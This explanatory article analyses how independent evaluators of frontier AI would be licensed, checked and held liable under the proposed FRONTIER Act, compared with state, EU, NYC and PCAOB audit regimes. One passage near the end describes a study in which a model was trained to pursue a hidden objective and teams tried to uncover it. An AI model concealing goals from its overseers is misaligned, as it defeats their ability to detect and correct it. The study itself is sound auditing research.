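An IVO would need a licence from the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get one, it would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, methods, staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules, including rules on disclosing where IVOs get their money.

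The IVO would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the report before officials saw it. Each report would have to describe any important limits on the IVO's access.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence on finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
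- The IVO departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk.
- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
- It breaks its other duties under the bill's section on verification.

The fourth ground is unusual because it depends on how an evaluator's verdicts turn out. An IVO could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to make the fix was to blame.

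This rule would punish leniency only if somebody discovered the failure. Suppose a careless IVO approves ten models, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. There is a 74% chance that none of them causes one within three years. If officials waited for an accident, the IVO would probably keep its licence for all three years, so they would need to re-check models that had caused no trouble.

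The rule could also encourage excessive warnings. An IVO could protect itself by listing every weakness it could think of and recommending a fix for each, so that it could point to the relevant paragraph if a catastrophe followed. A report with 200 recommendations would be safer for the IVO than one with five, but much less useful to the developer, who needs to know which weaknesses matter.

Officials may also hesitate to close one of only a few IVOs. When Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, four large accounting firms remained. In 2005 KPMG, one of the four, admitted criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case against it instead of risking another collapse. The bill allows regulations that require corrective action short of revocation, and these might be used more often.

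### Support for the bill and objections to it

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, and OpenAI supports it. The bill went to two committees of the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July and was still in committee in September. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Weil's objection, that developers would hire their own referees, applies to both the auditor and the IVO. A licence sets a minimum standard, but a developer could still pick the most lenient IVO that met it.

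Kalkar and colleagues object to the bill's narrow scope. They argue that a system built around frontier companies and catastrophic risks would produce evaluators who are good at answering developers' questions but poorly prepared to help a hospital or school decide whether to use a product. Their organisations evaluate AI in everyday settings, so they would benefit from a broader system. But they have a good point about timing, because the first licences will influence which skills people train in.

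### State laws on outside audits

Several states acted before Congress, and their laws divide the job in different ways.

| Measure | Who must have an audit | Who approves the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | No named authority |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | The Government Operations Agency, by 2028 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody, as the pilot is voluntary | The Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs |
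| Ohio HB 628 (a bill) | Nobody | The state attorney general |

Illinois will require audits but doesn't name anyone to approve the auditors, who need only be competent and financially independent of the companies. California will approve evaluators, though developers won't have to use them. A separate California law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether independent verification organizations (IVOs) are worth having.

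The Illinois and California laws could work well together if Illinois accepted evaluators that California had approved. Otherwise, an Illinois developer could hire a firm that had failed to qualify in California.

Connecticut gives companies a reason to volunteer for verification. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a verified company can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which may help it defend a lawsuit. But this also gives a company that expects lawsuits good reason to look for a lenient IVO.

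### Europe's rules for outside evaluators

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, developers promise to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk. They can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is realistic, given the shortage of experts, but it means that the shortage can excuse a developer from an outside check. A strict definition of "qualified" could therefore lead to fewer evaluations.

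The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and independence these evaluators should have, and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

The AI Act has firmer rules for notified bodies, the organisations that certify some high-risk products, such as certain biometric systems. A notified body must be independent of the company it assesses and of that company's competitors. It may not help design the product or sell consulting services that would compromise its judgement. National authorities appoint and monitor notified bodies and can suspend them, and the Commission can investigate a body if it doubts that body's competence. However, notified bodies do not certify general-purpose models, and many makers of high-risk systems may assess their own products.

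The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, sets the clearest limits on long relationships between auditors and the companies they audit. The largest platforms must pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditor must not sell the platform other services related to the audit in the 12 months before or after it. It can audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result.

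Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators to reduce familiarity and capture, though new evaluators know less about the company they are evaluating. One compromise would be to replace a third of the team each year, so that nobody stays longer than three years and most of the team always knows the company.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has required outside audits of AI hiring tools since 2023, so it offers evidence of how such a law works in practice. Under Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The law bars anyone who helped develop or use the tool, or who has a direct financial interest in the employer or the vendor, from serving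 as the auditor.

The law sets no pass mark and does not license auditors. An employer can publish an audit showing large differences and keep using the software, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Few employers published anything at first. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or less than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is exempt or is ignoring the law.

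The New York State Comptroller then examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's consumer agency had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews.

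Weak enforcement makes it cheap to ignore the law. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day can count as a separate violation, so a month of violations could cost $44,000. If the city catches one violation in 17, the expected cost is about $2,600, and lower still for a company the city never examines.

The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, which mainly concern whether the city notices missing or incomplete audits. Neither set of figures shows whether the audits employers published were any good.

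### Re-checking an evaluator's work

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. This would partly make up for letting developers choose their own IVOs, because a lenient IVO could not be sure that its findings would go unchecked. The bill does not specify how often the Under Secretary should use this power, and an underfunded office might rarely use it.

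Kalkar and colleagues want an oversight body to inspect evaluations regularly. It would examine some at random, along with those that had high stakes or drew credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures would stop it from getting new work.

Random inspections can deter bad work even if inspectors skip most evaluations. Suppose an evaluator does 50 evaluations a year, five of them badly, and inspectors examine five chosen at random. They have a 42% chance of picking at least one bad evaluation in a year, and an 81% chance over three years. Frontier evaluations may be few enough for inspectors to examine them all. Seven developers with two reports a year each would produce only 14.

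An inspector can read the evaluator's files or repeat the tests. Reading the files takes less work and shows whether the evaluator followed its plan, but a well-documented evaluation may still have tried only weakly to bring out a dangerous ability. Repeating the tests is better at exposing this, but the results need careful interpretation. Fathomai's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input can produce different outputs. If an evaluator gets dangerous help in 12 of 200 attempts and an inspector gets it in 20, the evaluator may have done nothing wrong, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

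Another option is to test the evaluators on a problem with a known answer. Forensic laboratories sometimes mix simulated cases into ordinary work, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest doing the same with AI evaluators. An inspector could plant a dangerous behaviour in a model and see which evaluators find it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried something similar at Anthropic, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover what it was. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had only black-box access and could not see the training data, failed. Such an exercise measures competence better than a certificate does, and can also show when poor access caused a failure. But evaluators who knew it was an exercise would probably try harder than usual, and a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one.

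### Liability for bad evaluations

Investors can sue financial auditors whose work they relied on. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would make a licensed IVO immune from suits over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury.

The exception is very narrow. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and treatments. The victim would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the IVO had acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. An IVO that skipped an important test to save money would probably be safe. If the result was a cyberattack that destroyed $10 billion of property but injured nobody, victims could not sue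 the IVO even for deliberate misconduct.

The case for immunity is that one lawsuit could bankrupt an evaluator whose yearly income is a tiny fraction of the damage. Few people would enter that business, and those who did might refuse to assess the most dangerous models, which most need assessment.

As with insurers, full liability would also deter an IVO less once the damage exceeded what it could pay. Suppose an IVO with assets of $20 million can save $200,000 by dropping a test, but doing so adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe for which a court would hold it responsible. The added risk would cost the IVO at most $20,000 on average, so it would still save money by dropping the test.

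Liability is more useful against smaller and more frequent harms, but it can be slow. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, approved the quality system of a French firm that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. The fraud was discovered in 2010, but a Paris appeal court did not confirm TÜV's negligence until 2021. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability, so there should at least be money to pay victims.

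As a middle ground between immunity and ruinous liability, Congress could make IVOs liable for gross negligence up to, say, ten times their fee. For a $5 million assessment, the cap would be $50 million, which is enough to make skipping tests expensive, and an insurer might be willing to cover it.

### An auditor of auditors

Kalkar and colleagues base their inspections on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created this non-profit body in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to register and inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Companies fund it through a mandatory fee, and the SEC approves its budget.

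The PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The accounts may still have been correct, and the rate for all audits is probably lower because inspectors pick riskier ones. But these auditors were mostly licensed professionals using settled methods, more than 20 years after inspections began. AI evaluators have no settled methods and would probably do worse.

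Auditors have also corrupted the inspections. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and used leaked lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine to improve the files beforehand. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and staff cheating on training exams. The same could easily happen in AI, where inspectors and evaluators would come from the same small group.

An AI version would also need many of the field's few experts. Besides the evaluators and the inspecting body, Kalkar and colleagues want separate organisations to set standards, validate methods, certify individuals, manage the money and settle disputes. If the inspecting body and these five organisations each needed 15 technical experts, they would take 90 people from a field that Brundage and colleagues estimate has only a few hundred. Existing bodies such as NIST could do some of the work, and a new system might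 begin with only the inspections and the fund.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single clearinghouse for accreditation and funding. This would need fewer people than two separate bodies, but an evaluator in a dispute with the clearinghouse could lose both its accreditation and its income. Kalkar and colleagues would put the fund under the oversight body but give it separate governors.

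### Who checks the licensing office

Any body that checks evaluators needs checking too, so layers could be added forever, but in practice extra ones soon stop being useful. Suppose an evaluator misses 20% of dangerous models, and an inspector misses 20% of the ones that get past the evaluator. Then 4% get past both, and a third checker that misses 20% of those would reduce this to 0.8%.

These figures assume that the checkers fail for unrelated reasons. If there is a 10% chance that the same political pressure silences all of them, one checker misses 28% of dangerous models, two miss about 14%, and three still miss about 11%. Adding more checkers can never bring the figure below 10%. A second checker is therefore worth much more if different people appoint and fund it.

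The PCAOB shows how vulnerable a single overseer can be. Its guaranteed source of income did not protect its leaders. The SEC replaced the entire board in 2018, removed its chair in 2021 and pushed out another in 2025. That year the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate's budget rules blocked the plan.

The FRONTIER Act's licensing office would have less protection. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill does not mention a fixed term or Senate confirmation. The Commerce Department also oversees CAISI, where two directors left within about three months in 2026. A Secretary who disliked strict evaluators could appoint someone to license lenient ones, or leave the office too short of staff to order re-checks. Developers would still have their six-monthly reports and could truthfully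 say that a federally licensed body had approved their safeguards.

The bill provides some checks from outside the department. The GAO would report to Congress every year on the market for IVOs and anything that threatened their independence. State attorneys general could choose to receive the IVOs' reports and could sue developers that broke the rules. A similar outside check worked in New York, where a state official with no responsibility for the city's audit law exposed how badly the city was enforcing it.

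Neither the GAO nor a state could revoke an IVO's licence, however. The public would see only redacted reports, because the bill exempts the IVOs' submissions from freedom of information requests. If a state attorney general thought a developer had redacted too much, the Under Secretary would decide the dispute. An independent panel or a court would be a better judge, since the redacted passages might show that the Under Secretary had licensed a poor evaluator.
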